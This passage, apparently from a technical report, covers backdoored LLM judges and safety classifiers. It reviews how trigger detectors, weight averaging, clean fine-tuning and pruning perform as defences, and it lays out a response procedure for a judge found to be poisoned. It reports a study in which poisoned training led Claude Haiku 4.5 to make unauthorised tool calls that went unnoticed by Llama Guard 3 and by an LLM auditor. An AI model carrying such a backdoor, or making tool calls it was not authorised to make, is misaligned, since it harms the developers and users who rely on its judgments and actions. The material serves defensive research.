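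Looking for triggers in each incoming text worked badly when Tong and colleagues tested it on their poisoned LLM judges. A detector of unusual words caught 94% of the texts with a rare-word trigger but also flagged 82.5% of ordinary texts. A detector based on the judge's internal calculations caught none of the texts with the trigger and still flagged 20% of ordinary ones. A language model that looked for contradictions between the judge's explanations and its scores flagged ordinary texts more often than poisoned ones.

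### Repairing a poisoned judge

Tong and colleagues also tried three repairs. The table shows how each repair affected the judge that scored single answers, after an attacker with full access had planted the rare-word trigger. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answers an average score of 1.6 out of 5.

| Repair | Answers with the trigger given the top score | Mean score for those answers | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers |
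|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.9 | 45% |
| Averaging the weights of two judges | 0% | 1.6 | 53.8% |
| Further training on clean data | 6.3% | 2.8 | 35% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 75% | 4.7 | 25% |

The column of top scores overstates how well further training worked. Answers with the trigger still scored more than a point higher than they deserved, which could decide a close comparison between two models. Worked examples left most of the backdoor in place and made the judge less accurate.

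Averaging worked even though both judges were poisoned. Both started from the same base model, but one scored single answers and the other picked the better of two. If each judge's weights are the base model's weights plus a change learned in training, the average is

base weights + ½ × (first judge's change) + ½ × (second judge's change)

Any part of a backdoor that only one judge has learned is therefore at half strength. Tong and colleagues believe this weakens the backdoor until it no longer controls the score, while the judges' shared ability to grade remains.

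Averaging worked less well when the judge had to choose between two answers. The averaged judge still chose the attacker's answer 59% of the time, down from 95%. When the attacker had only minimal access, averaging raised the rate from 31% to 46%. Each test used only 80 prompts, so the 0% result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

For averaging to work on a large safety classifier, several conditions would have to hold:

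- The developer has a second classifier with the same architecture and base model. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks usually produces nonsense.
- The two classifiers have not learned the same backdoor in the same way. Two versions trained on the same poisoned file probably have.
- Half of the learned change is too little to keep the backdoor working but enough to keep the classifier accurate. Larger models may learn backdoors more firmly, so results from a seven-billion-parameter judge may not apply.
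- The averaged classifier still meets strict limits on false positives. Its probabilities will have changed, so the developer must set a new threshold.

Further training may leave a backdoor intact if the trigger never appears in the clean data. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining text survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Developers who know the trigger can train against the backdoor with correctly labeled examples that contain the trigger. They still need to check that reworded versions of the trigger do not activate the backdoor.

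Removing parts of the network is also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, the success rate of attacks that suppressed refusals fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models kept only about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. For attacks that changed a model's tone, removing 90% of the parameters raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81% and reduced the general knowledge score to the level of guessing.

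Tong and colleagues could measure how well their repairs worked because they knew the trigger. A developer who only suspects a backdoor could plant a harmless one in a copy of the judge and test whether the repair removes it. A repair that fails this test is too weak, but one that passes may still leave a real backdoor in place, because the attacker may have used more samples or a different kind of trigger.

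### What to do after finding poison

A repair may work as a stopgap, but retraining from verified data is safer. Nobody seems to have published a standard procedure for handling a poisoned judge, so these steps are based on the experiments and on ordinary security practice.

1. **Stop the spread.** Stop using the judge to train policies, filter data or approve releases. Keep copies of its weights, training data and logs, because they are needed to find the source.

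2. **Roll back.** Return to the last version trained before the earliest suspicious sample entered the data, which may be several versions back. A classifier that protects a live product needs a replacement before it is switched off. The older version may miss recent jailbreaks, so the operator may need a stricter threshold or human review for a while.

3. **Trace the source.** Use the records of origin to find everything the same person, account, script or rule contributed. Check the evaluation set and the examples that set the threshold as well, or a poisoned test may approve the new judge.

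4. **Retrain from verified data.** Start from a trusted base model, not from the poisoned judge's weights. If the investigation found a trigger, test the new judge with it and with variations of it. Run the same tests on older versions, since the poison may have entered earlier than the records suggest.

5. **Re-examine everything the judge influenced.** List every policy trained on its scores, every dataset it filtered, and every other judge that learned from its outputs. Run the new judge on the original, unfiltered data and inspect the cases where its decision differs. Harmful documents that the old judge kept should come out, and harmless ones that it removed should go back in.

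Policies need tests for the specific behaviour that the poisoned judge rewarded, with and without the trigger. General safety checks can miss that behaviour, as *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) shows. In that study, poisoned training taught Claude Haiku 4.5 to make unauthorised calls to a tool. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 13 of 409 sampled training records, but none for those calls. A language model instructed to audit the records raised 22 flags, only one of them correct. According to the paper, a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have found the unauthorised calls.

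If a policy has learned the bad behaviour, the safest remedy is to return to a version from before it was trained on the poisoned judge's scores and retrain it with the new judge. If that would take too long, developers can restrict what the policy can do and monitor its actions. Hu and colleagues recommend monitoring all deployed agents, because developers cannot guarantee that their training data is clean.
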